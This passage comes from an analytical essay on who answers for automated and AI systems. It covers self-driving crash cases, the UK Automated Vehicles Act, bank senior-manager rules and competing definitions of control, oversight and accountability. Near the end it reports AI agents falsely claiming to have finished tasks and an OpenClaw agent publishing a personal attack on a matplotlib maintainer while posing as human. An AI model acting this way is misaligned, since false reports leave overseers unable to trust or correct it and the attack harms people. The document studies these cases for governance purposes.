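The criminal case concerned only those last few seconds. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to another county's attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her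 lawyer argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car alone.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* records that Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, so their claim never went to trial. The NTSB obtained a detailed account of the company's conduct, but it doesn't assign blame and could not punish Uber, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The prosecutor could have charged Uber but did not, and published no explanation.

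### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for failures they had limited control over.

Elish's main examples are older than self-driving cars. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument showed the level of cooling water directly, and the tank they used to infer it was misleading, but newspapers blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They pulled the nose up instead of lowering it, and 228 people died. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. Airbus had begun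 to replace that type of speed sensor but had not yet reached this aircraft.

Aviation rules contribute to the problem. According to Elish, regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

The article is about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Elish also accepts that some operators escape blame. In the 1980s, for example, software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses in patients, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the story came out, investigators had already spent months on the causes and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

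Tempe fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had more than nominal control, since she had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, and she was breaking a rule she knew about. But the NTSB also describes consistent research that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber gave one person a job that people reliably do badly, then hardly checked whether she was doing it. Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but she was the only criminal defendant.

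### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Miami divided the blame for a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

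Tesla usually defended Autopilot cases by blaming the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This had worked in an earlier trial, where the driver had been drinking. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla owed $19.5 million in compensatory damages to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

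The plaintiffs said that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on that kind of road, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Only Tesla could have added any of them. McGee controlled the car that night, but Tesla had decided where drivers could use Autopilot and how closely the system would monitor them.

Tesla's supporters have a serious case because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's assistance features. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups argue to the appeal court that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They add that braking for objects outside the lane could itself cause accidents, and that verdicts like this one will discourage companies from offering safety features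 at all.

The point about braking is fair, since Uber's engineers had also worried about false alarms. The argument is weaker on monitoring. In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida involving Autopilot, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect when drivers stop paying attention. A jury could reasonably expect a manufacturer to have considered that advice by 2019.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in the summer. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court in July to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).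 That limit would reduce them to about $128 million.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash. Even if it stands, another jury could divide the blame differently, so drivers and manufacturers can't use it to predict who will have to answer for what.

### Four roles in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, largely settles in advance who answers for a self-driving vehicle. Under the Act, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel autonomously safely and legally.

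This definition excludes both Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot, because each relied on a person to keep watching. Vasquez and McGee would still have been fully liable as drivers under British law. The Act therefore protects people who aren't expected to watch the road, but does little for safety drivers like Vasquez.

| Role | Who holds it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Whoever is controlling the vehicle | The driving, as in any other car |
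| Authorised self-driving entity | The company, such as a carmaker or software developer, that takes on responsibility when the vehicle is authorised | Whether the vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally |
| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but isn't driving | Insurance, the vehicle's condition, being fit to drive, and taking over when the vehicle demands it |
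| Licensed operator | The company that runs journeys without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi firm | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |

The user-in-charge has immunity from offences that arise from how the vehicle drives itself. If the car speeds or jumps a red light, that person commits no offence.

The most important limit on the immunity is the "transition demand", a signal from the vehicle that the user-in-charge must take control within a set period. The vehicle must keep driving itself safely during that period, and must handle the situation safely if nobody responds. The immunity ends when the user takes control or when the period runs out, whichever comes first.

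Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct human control, such as the ability to override a machine, from indirect control, the trust people can place in its performance. Britain is moving from direct to indirect control for authorised vehicles. The US transport department's guidance had already stopped assuming that an automated vehicle needs a human driver. Trust in a machine requires someone to answer for it, and in Britain that is the authorised entity.

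### One journey, minute by minute

Suppose a woman drives to work in a car with an authorised motorway feature that gives her 30 seconds to respond to a transition demand.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | She drives from her house to the motorway | She does |
| 8:12 | She turns the feature on and stops watching the road | The authorised entity |
| 8:25 | The car exceeds a temporary speed limit | The authorised entity, to the regulator |
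| 8:40:00 | The car detects roadworks and issues a transition demand | Still the authorised entity |
| 8:40:20 | She takes the wheel | She does |
| 8:55 | She parks and takes a robotaxi across the city centre | The robotaxi's authorised entity for the driving, and its licensed operator for handling a breakdown |

If she is asleep at 8:40, she loses her immunity 30 seconds later. The car might then stop in a lane of moving traffic, and another vehicle might hit it. Each party would answer for something they could have prevented. She could face prosecution as if she had been driving, and the company could have to explain to the regulator why its car stopped there.

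The hardest case comes just after 8:40:20. If she hits a cone two seconds after taking the wheel, she is legally the driver, although she has barely had time to look around. A court would presumably consider what a competent driver could have done in those two seconds. Elish's criticism of autopilots applies here, because a company could satisfy the rule with a warning that looks adequate on paper. Regulators can reduce this risk by testing handovers with ordinary, distracted people before authorising a feature. She would at least get a 30-second warning, whereas Uber's software alerted Vasquez a fifth of a second before impact.

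Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who no longer has to wait for someone to prove fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, which may be the manufacturer.

The authorised entity doesn't inherit the driver's criminal liability, so there may be nobody guilty of careless driving when software causes a death. The regulator can instead fine the company, order it to fix the problem or make amends, and suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. Withdrawal is also a means of control, because it takes an unsafe system off the road. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false information, and individual managers can be liable too. The Act also provides for inspectors, separate from the regulator, who investigate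 accidents to learn from them without assigning blame, as the NTSB does.

Most of this is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilots of self-driving taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027. The pilots have a separate permit scheme for passenger services. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still gathering evidence on how authorisation and operator licensing should work. On that timetable, nobody is legally a user-in-charge in 2026, and no court has tested the immunity.

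### The executive who must take reasonable steps

Britain's Senior Managers regime makes individuals answer for parts of a bank. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since March 2016, banks have had to give each senior manager a written statement of their responsibilities. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, must approve the person before they start.

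To penalise a senior manager under the regime's duty of responsibility, the regulator has to prove three things:

1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it or stop it continuing.

The consequences include fines, public censure and a ban from the industry. This fits Bovens's definition of accountability almost exactly. The third condition makes it fairer than automatic blame, because a manager who did everything reasonable is not liable.

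At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, so its head of operations did the job as well, without experience in safety management. Under a regime like the British one, a regulator could have asked that person who had approved the cut from two operators to one, and what they had done after supervisors caught 18 drivers using their phones. Vasquez might still have faced charges, but somebody with power over staffing would also have had to answer to the regulator.

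### "Overall accountability" and the human in the loop

Financial regulators have started to prefer this approach for AI. In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, questioned the use of a human in the loop to govern AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

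There are good reasons for this view. Human review has known weaknesses, and no reviewer can keep up with an automated trading system. A senior executive can also pay for better monitoring, hire more staff or take a product off the market, which a loan officer cannot do.

But accountability does not replace control. Fining an executive three years later won't help a baker who needs a wrong refusal corrected this morning. If banks took the officials' suggestion as permission to remove reviewers without adding another safeguard, they would lose some control, and their executives would be no more accountable than before. A better reading is that the executive should decide where human review works and be ready to defend that decision.

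### Can an executive answer for a supplier's model?

The bank with the faulty credit-scoring program is a hard case for the regime. Suppose its head of lending is an approved senior manager and the software company won't let the bank inspect the model. The head of lending must then answer for a program they can't examine or fix.

British regulators have already penalised an executive over a supplier's technology, though the case did not involve AI. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers onto a new computer system built and run by Sabis, a company in the same group. Many customers could not use their accounts properly, and the bank did not return to normal until December. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised Sabis adequately, and that he had relied too readily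 on Sabis's assurances that it was prepared.

Abarca did not have to repair Sabis's system himself. His failure concerned the evidence TSB obtained before it went ahead. The head of lending can likewise do a good deal without opening the model:

- test each update on past applications, including those of self-employed people, before it goes live;
- require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available;
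- give the analyst who watches the refusals authority to suspend the program;
- keep enough trained staff to make loans without it.

Under the PRA's 2023 principles on model risk, the banks covered should likewise validate their own use of a supplier's model and monitor its results. An executive who has done this can properly explain the decision to use the model, even if they can't explain its inner workings. They control how the model is used, which is what they should answer for.

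Naming a responsible executive stops working if that executive cannot refuse the product or turn it off. A supplier may change a model without notice, or every competing product may depend on the same underlying model. The bank may also have dismissed the people who used to do the work. An executive who inherits such an arrangement is close to being in a moral crumple zone. The "reasonable steps" test should protect an executive who tried to change the arrangement and failed, but then the regulator may be able to hold only the bank to account.

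A carmaker may likewise license its driving software from another firm and be unable to inspect or alter it. The Automated Vehicles Act requires the authorised entity to be capable of meeting its obligations, so the regulator can refuse to authorise that carmaker and require a company that can fix the software to take the role. Bank regulators approve the senior manager but generally not the credit-scoring model or its supplier. The Act therefore works better for dangers in the technology itself, and the Senior Managers regime for dangers in how a business uses it.

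Financial regulators have some power over suppliers. Under rules in force since January 2025, they can supervise "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but only after the Treasury has designated them. A small credit-scoring company is very unlikely to qualify. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use. The most useful guidance would state when an executive must reject a model because the supplier won't provide enough evidence about it.

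## How the cases compare and how to separate the terms

An executive who answers for a supplier's model but can't inspect or change it is in a similar position to a loan officer who signs refusals or an employee who approves an AI agent's payments. The table lists the main cases and the gap each leaves.

| Case | Who can see | Who can change or stop it in time | Who must answer, to whom, with what consequence | Gap |
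|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Independent experts | An undefined "we" | Nobody in particular | Watched, but nobody answers |
| GDPR, loan refusals with a hurried reviewer | The officer, for 72 seconds | The officer, on paper | The bank, to the data protection authority, with fines; the officer, to the bank | Answerable but unable to intervene |
| SCHUFA before the 2023 judgment | SCHUFA | The lender | The lender, which could not explain the score | Does not fit |
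| EU AI Act, hiring filter | The recruiter and the chain | The recruiter, if the chain allows it | Both companies, to a national authority, with fines | None on paper |
| Bank with an ISO 42001 certificate | The analyst | The supplier's engineer | The head of lending, to the financial regulator | Answerable but unable to intervene |
| Singapore, purchasing agent | The approver, one request at a time | The product team; the approver for single payments | The company and the approver; no consequence given | Answerable but unable to intervene |
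| US directive on autonomous weapons | Trained operators | Operators of supervised weapons only | Commanders, to their superiors, under military rules | One body judges itself |
| Frontier developers' policies | The company | The company | Executives, mostly to their own board | One body judges itself |
| Anthropic's security tests | Nobody at the time | Anthropic | Anthropic, to nobody who could penalise it | Able to intervene but unwatched |
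| AISI's security test | Its own staff | AISI | AISI, to ministers and through them Parliament | Does not fit |
| Tempe crash | The safety driver | The safety driver | The driver, to a criminal court; prosecutors did not charge Uber | Does not fit |
| Automated Vehicles Act | The authorised company | The company, or the user after a handover | The company, to the regulator, with fines or loss of authorisation | None on paper |
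| Senior Managers regime | The executive, through tests and reports | The executive, by withdrawing the model | The executive, to the FCA or PRA, with fines or a ban | None, unless the supplier holds the power |

### Four gaps and four remedies

Each gap needs its own remedy. Where experts monitor but nobody is held to account, there needs to be a forum that can impose consequences. More monitoring would only produce more reports that nobody acts on. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) places the evaluators of frontier AI in this position, because they can examine and warn but cannot stop anything.

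People who are answerable but unable to intervene need either the power and time to act or protection from blame. Replacing them with more careful people will not help much, because the replacements could not intervene either. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

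Anthropic could have stopped its tests on any day, but it needed an alarm because nobody was reading the transcripts. The prospect of a large fine might have given it a reason to install one, but only before the tests went wrong. A body that judges itself may already have good alarms and a working way to stop, so it needs an outside forum that also hears the people it harms.

Some cases fit none of these descriptions. At Tempe, the safety driver could watch the car and stop it, and she had to answer to a court for failing to do so, but Uber's managers did not have to answer to one. The lender in the SCHUFA case could grant the loan but lacked the information to explain the refusal. AISI investigated its own test but also answers to ministers and Parliament.

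The table also compares unlike things. The Automated Vehicles Act comes out well partly because nobody has had to rely on it yet, while the incidents show arrangements at their worst.

### Control before, oversight after

This section describes three proposals for separating the terms. Manheim and Homewood divide them by time and by level in the organisation. In their scheme, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use, and aims to prevent failures. It includes programmed limits, sandboxes and shutdown procedures. Oversight takes place after the event, or at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people reasons to avoid them next time. They call control and oversight together "supervision".

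They class liability as oversight, along with audits, appeals and accident reports, because it works after the harm. They put accountability outside the scheme and treat it as something oversight can support but not guarantee. This is a little awkward, since being made to pay is one of the most common consequences a forum can impose.

Some oversight is preventive, such as testing a system by attacking it before its release, or using software that alerts a person to something odd. But Manheim and Homewood point out that preventive oversight ultimately needs control, because somebody has to act on the findings.

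They recommend that organisations document each method in seven fields. The right-hand column shows the entries for a bank that has now given its analyst the power to suspend the credit-scoring program.

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the oversight or control | Suspension of the credit-scoring program |
| Time and type | During use; human control |
| Risks it reduces | Wrongful refusals after an update |
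| Human involvement | The analyst checks refusals daily and can suspend the program |
| Conditions for it to work | Same-day figures; staff who can lend without the program |
| Ways it can fail | A rise too slow to notice; nobody covering the analyst's holiday |
| Review plan | A rehearsal every quarter and after every update |

The fields on conditions and failures are the most valuable, because to complete them the bank must consider what happens when the analyst is on holiday. But no field records who must answer if the analyst does nothing, or which body may question that person.

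Manheim and Homewood also adapt part of a Microsoft model to grade a team's supervision on five levels:

1. The team hasn't defined the risks, or uses methods without measuring them, and publishes no documentation. Manheim and Homewood regard controls at this level as "safety-washing".
2. The team publicises its methods but has a patchy view of the risks and misses important ones, often while claiming to have covered them.
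3. The team maps risks and methods publicly and correctly, but doesn't monitor every important risk.
4. The team matches suitable methods to the risks and publishes this with the model, but only for some stages of development, or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews.
5. The team covers all appropriate risks, including those that makers of similar systems have disclosed. It publishes its methods before even internal use, and watches for new risks.

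The scale measures openness as well as quality, so a careful hospital that published nothing would score badly. Its top level is hard for frontier developers to reach because they often use models internally before telling the public anything about them.

For teams with no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates: coverage, detection and remediation. They don't define the rates, but there is a natural reading. Suppose the bank's program wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Reviewers look at 90% of those cases, notice the error in 60% of the ones they look at, and correct 50% of the errors they notice:

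0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.27.

The reviewers look at 900 cases, notice 540 errors and correct 270. The other 730 people stay refused, although the bank can truthfully advertise that humans review 90% of its refusals. Raising coverage to 100% would increase the share of errors corrected only from 27% to 30%. Perfect detection would raise it to 45% and perfect remediation to 54%, so this bank should first find out why reviewers leave half of the errors they notice uncorrected. Perhaps they need a manager's permission to reverse a refusal.

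The metric has serious limits. A correction after six months counts as much as one made the same day, and a reviewer who overturned every refusal would score perfectly on detection. The bank also has to know how many errors there were, which usually means planting some.

### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) set aside the image of a loop and ask what the human causes. They compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision has to pass through, and a human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process already running on its own.

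We can apply this test by asking what happens if the person goes home. The loan officer was in the loop if the refusals pile up unsent, and at most on the loop if they go out anyway. For Baum and Laux, moving from approval to veto changes the kind of role the human has, because a decision now takes effect unless the human objects. An older scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" only one step away from "the human has a limited time to veto", as if the second gave the machine just slightly more authority.

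The on-the-loop position can be divided by when the person acts. A person can watch in real time, review past decisions and adjust future ones, or set limits in advance and revise them as the system runs. Correction counts as real-time if the person can act before a decision takes effect, so a weekly review qualifies if the decisions wait for it.

Baum and Laux treat legal oversight as a demanding version of being on the loop. The overseer must be systematically prepared, consciously monitor the system and be able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. An officer who approves every refusal without reading it is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux therefore think Article 14 of the AI Act can protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR, whose wording seems to call for a human in the loop.

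One person can hold both positions, but someone who helps to run a process is badly placed to judge it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns, as the bank's analyst does. An overseer can also lose independence gradually. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor's sense of danger now follows the system's warnings. The doctor can still override an alarm, but may no longer notice what the system misses.

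The scheme does not fit one part of Article 14. The two-person rule for biometric matches is a gate, yet it appears under the title "Human oversight", a term Baum and Laux reserve for switches. They say they are not trying to interpret the Act's terms, but regulators will have to. Their taxonomy also covers only what people do while a system is in service, so it leaves out courts.

### Oversight as the umbrella

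Manheim and Homewood borrow their divisions of time and level from a 2021 framework for autonomous weapons by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, who use the words quite differently. In their framework, oversight is the whole arrangement, and control and accountability are parts of it. Following Bovens, they treat accountability as the form of control that works after the event.

The framework has three layers and three phases, which make nine cells. The Dutch armed forces' existing arrangements for conventional weapons fill them roughly as follows.

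| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The UN or NATO issues a mission mandate | Planners follow the military targeting process | The government reports to parliament |
| People and technology | Commanders set rules of engagement | A forward air controller directs the release of weapons | A report on each use goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technology | Staff set the weapon's control status | Some guided missiles correct their course | Analysts assess the damage |

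In the grid's middle cell, the operator of an autonomous weapon could no longer direct its individual actions. Above that cell, the targeting process continues, but no independent body monitors the weapon during use. An after-action report would then have less evidence to draw on, so the failure of control would also cause accountability to fail.

This is the best of the three schemes for finding a missing institution. Its weakness is that it calls all nine cells "oversight". An army with two cells empty could still claim that its weapons are under human oversight, even though the two missing institutions might be the ones that could have stopped an attack.

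### One stop button, three classifications

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to halt a high-risk system. The three schemes classify this power and related cases differently.

| | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux | Verdiesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the stop button during use | Control | Correction from on the loop; oversight if the person is properly prepared | Control, as a part of oversight |
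| A monthly audit that can change nothing | Oversight | Not oversight, since the auditor can't intervene | A part of oversight |
| A fine after the harm | Oversight from outside | Outside the scheme | Accountability, as a part of oversight |

Even Manheim and Homewood's distinction between oversight and control is blurry here. They describe "active oversight" as watching in real time and intervening, so the recruiter with a stop button is overseeing until pressing it and controlling from then on.

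The disagreement could matter in court. Suppose a regulator fines a company because the employees who watched its hiring filter had no way to stop it. The company had no human oversight under Baum and Laux's definition. Its lawyers could cite Manheim and Homewood to argue that it had oversight and lacked only control, and that the title of Article 14 mentions only oversight. That argument should fail because the article's text lists the stop function, but a clearer title would have prevented it.

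Baum and Laux's test is the most useful of the three for reading a procedure, because it depends on facts anyone can check. It doesn't help determine who must answer.

### A rule for drafters

Drafters needn't wait for scholars to agree, because a clause can describe a power without classifying it. Each clause should specify six things:

- the holder, who has the power or duty;
- the object, meaning the decision, system or organisation it applies to;
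- the moment by which the holder must be able to act;
- the power itself, such as seeing, changing or stopping;
- the forum that can demand an explanation;
- the consequence that the forum can impose.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard for companies' public answers about who can say no. They want a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They would also accept an honest "we have not yet stopped anything." A law can rarely name a person, but it can require a company to do so. The tested stop is a good addition to the six. Their definition of control is less helpful because it includes accountability for failing to use it. Under that definition, a stop button would not count as control if nobody had to answer for failing to use it.

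Article 14(4)(e) is a good clause to practise on. It requires that overseers be able to intervene in a system or halt it with a stop button "or a similar procedure", as appropriate and proportionate. The holder, the object and the power are fairly clear. The moment is missing, and the forum and the fine are in other parts of the Act. For a hiring filter, it could read:

> The provider shall build in a function that prevents the system from issuing further decisions, and shall state how long a stop takes. The deployer shall assign an employee who can use that function without asking permission. The deployer shall delay each decision long enough for this employee to stop it before it takes effect. If the employee could not have stopped a decision in time, the deployer shall explain why to the market surveillance authority, which may fine the deployer.

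This changes the law as well as clarifying it. A night's delay does a supermarket little harm when it is rejecting job applicants, but the same delay would be absurd for a system that manages a power grid. Legislators would have to set different moments for different uses. Article 14 leaves that choice to whoever first interprets the words "appropriate and proportionate", usually the provider.

Singapore's framework has a harder sentence, under which organisations and "the humans who oversee them" both remain accountable for what agents do. It has holders and an object, but no moment, power, forum or consequence. Since the framework is voluntary, a version for a purchasing agent would have to be advice:

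> The organisation should appoint a senior manager who sets the agent's payment limits and can suspend it within fifteen minutes. If the agent pays the wrong party, the organisation should explain the cause to whoever lost money within ten working days, and accept an independent mediator's decision on compensation. The board should question the manager about the limits and may remove them from the role. An employee who approved the payment should answer to the manager only for what they could have noticed in the request in the time allowed.

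The last sentence protects the person with the least power. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this division with the example of a reviewer who approves 300 of a loan agent's proposals a day, some of which wrongly freeze customers' accounts. Under European and Indian data protection law, accountability stays with the organisation, and the reviewer's hasty approvals are evidence that the organisation designed its oversight badly. The book adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's owner and its reviewer, so a company shouldn't assume that judges will make up for a poorly written clause.

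Governments may still want looser words in a declaration that rivals have to sign. A regulation or a contract has no such excuse.

### Liability without control

A lawyer could object that it is unnecessary to establish who can stop what, because employers, manufacturers and the insurers of self-driving cars can all have to pay for harm without being at fault. These arrangements compensate people without requiring the payer to control the event.

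That is correct, and the six-part rule allows the holder of a power and the payer to be different people, as long as the clause identifies both. Strict liability also works better when the payer could have acted earlier, as an employer can by training staff or an insurer can by charging a reckless manufacturer more.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about moral responsibility. In its example, a research leader's AI agent, which handles dozens of messages an hour, sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, a mistake that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. The philosopher David Shoemaker would say that the leader has nothing to answer for, because the leader had no opportunity at the time to respond to the reasons against sending it. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader had an earlier opportunity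 to take precautions against this type of harm, and that this is enough for the leader to owe the harmed author an explanation, even if the explanation shows that nobody was at fault.

They call this strict moral answerability, distinguish it from blame, and leave open the question of compensation. The argument is persuasive when applied to people who choose to deploy an agent and set its limits. It does not support charging the loan officer, who chose neither the program nor the 72 seconds.

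Liability also does not replace the other powers, because a confidential settlement can hide the cause of a failure. Manheim and Homewood argue against undisclosed accidents and no-fault settlements because other firms cannot learn from failures they never hear about.

### Will companies just fill in the boxes?

Precise roles may also invite box-ticking. A company could write a name beside each of the six items and carry on as before, with many sign-offs but no working way to stop the system. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) criticises much of the literature for treating governance structures as if they were governance power, when committees and compliance procedures don't guarantee that anyone can control the system. Hydari and Muzaffar distinguish controls, which regulate behaviour, from records such as sign-offs, which help a company defend a result afterwards.

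The objection is sound, but it applies more strongly to vague duties. Nobody can test whether a company has "appropriate oversight". If the form names Ms Tan as the person to suspend the agent within fifteen minutes, an inspector can telephone her on a Sunday, ask her to do it and time how long it takes.

The telephone call wouldn't prevent all gaming. A company might appoint a friendly forum, or do exactly what a clause requires while ignoring an obvious danger that the clause doesn't cover, so the law should keep a general duty of care. Published numbers can also mislead. Rosenbacke and colleagues advise against treating a count of stops as a score, and prefer to count how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also note that a written record changes nothing by itself, and that "the name is decoration" if the explanation in the record can't lead to a correction or a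 sanction.

### Agents too fast or too opaque to supervise

The rule is harder to apply when no human can follow the system. Manheim and Homewood identify two separate obstacles. Harm may occur before a person can react, or the person may see everything and not understand it. They give the example of AI-written changes to complicated software. Even the software's developers often can't predict the effects of these changes. Tests can catch some of the errors, but watching the changes in real time achieves little.

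If an agent that manages a telephone company's network can disconnect thousands of customers in under a second, an engineer could not react in time to stop it. A clause giving the engineer the power to do so "during operation" would be worthless. The engineer has to act earlier, for example by setting a limit of fifty disconnections, beyond which the software halts the agent and calls for a person. Stock exchanges do something similar when they stop trading at a price level fixed in advance, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out.

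Baum and colleagues call this approach anticipatory oversight and develop it in detail. Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes an agenda that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards, the person inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

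Inspection matters because harm can build up from harmless steps. In the research leader example, the agent declines meetings for good reasons, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. An approver who saw the refusals one at a time would probably have accepted them all. The leader has to see the pattern to learn that the agenda should have protected the students.

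For this to work, the agenda must include reasons and exceptions, the person inspecting the records must be able to understand them, and revisions must reach the agent quickly and reliably. The leader answers for a careless agenda or a skipped inspection, and the provider answers if its system failed to follow a sensible agenda. Both can owe a full explanation for the same harm.

The six-part rule works reasonably well for the fast agent, since every item can be filled in once the moment of oversight is moved earlier. Opacity is harder to handle, because a person can hold a stop button and have no idea when to press it, in which case the clause describes a power that its holder cannot use. Inspection also depends on true records, and Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. They conclude that if the conditions for anticipatory oversight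 can't be met, the right response is to postpone the deployment rather than lower the standard.

Their account covers one person who supervises one or more agents. It doesn't cover agents that negotiate with each other or cases where an institution is in charge, so it leaves out the bank, the supermarket chain and most of the deployers that the laws address. They also admit that the paperwork could become "oversight theatre".

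### Systems that leave nobody to answer

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, go further and argue that some combinations of people, institutions and AI make accountability impossible. They call this constitutive unaccountability. They used 15 publications and 27 interviews with AI professionals to draw up 20 conditions that produce it, and turned each into a question. One condition, "nominal responsibility", is the familiar case of a person who is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene.

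Applying the questions to OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, turned up 17 of the 20 conditions. The main evidence is an incident in which an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's accounts made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. Many contributors had built the software, its licence disclaimed liability, and there was no central off switch.

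The score of 17 sounds worse than it is. Several conditions, such as lacking legal personality and being unable to learn from punishment, apply to every AI system, so even a well-run one would have a few points against it. Nguyen and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose an extreme case, and they relied on three public sources.

Their title also overstates the problem. They show that holding the software itself to account is impossible in principle, but somebody had installed the agent and let it post, and that person could have been held to account if anyone had known who it was. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by placing the conditions on a scale. Better management can remove some of them, and new laws could remove others. For the few that remain, they suggest making a human liable regardless of fault or restricting where the system may run.

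The drafting rule leads to a similar conclusion. For the matplotlib agent, the object is clear and a court could serve as the forum, but there is no known holder and nobody outside can stop the agent. A law could supply the holder by requiring operators to register an agent before it posts in public, and websites could supply the power to stop it by blocking unregistered agents. If nobody can understand a system well enough to know when to stop it, better wording won't help, and the clause should prohibit that use of the system until its drafter can name a holder and a power the holder is able to use.
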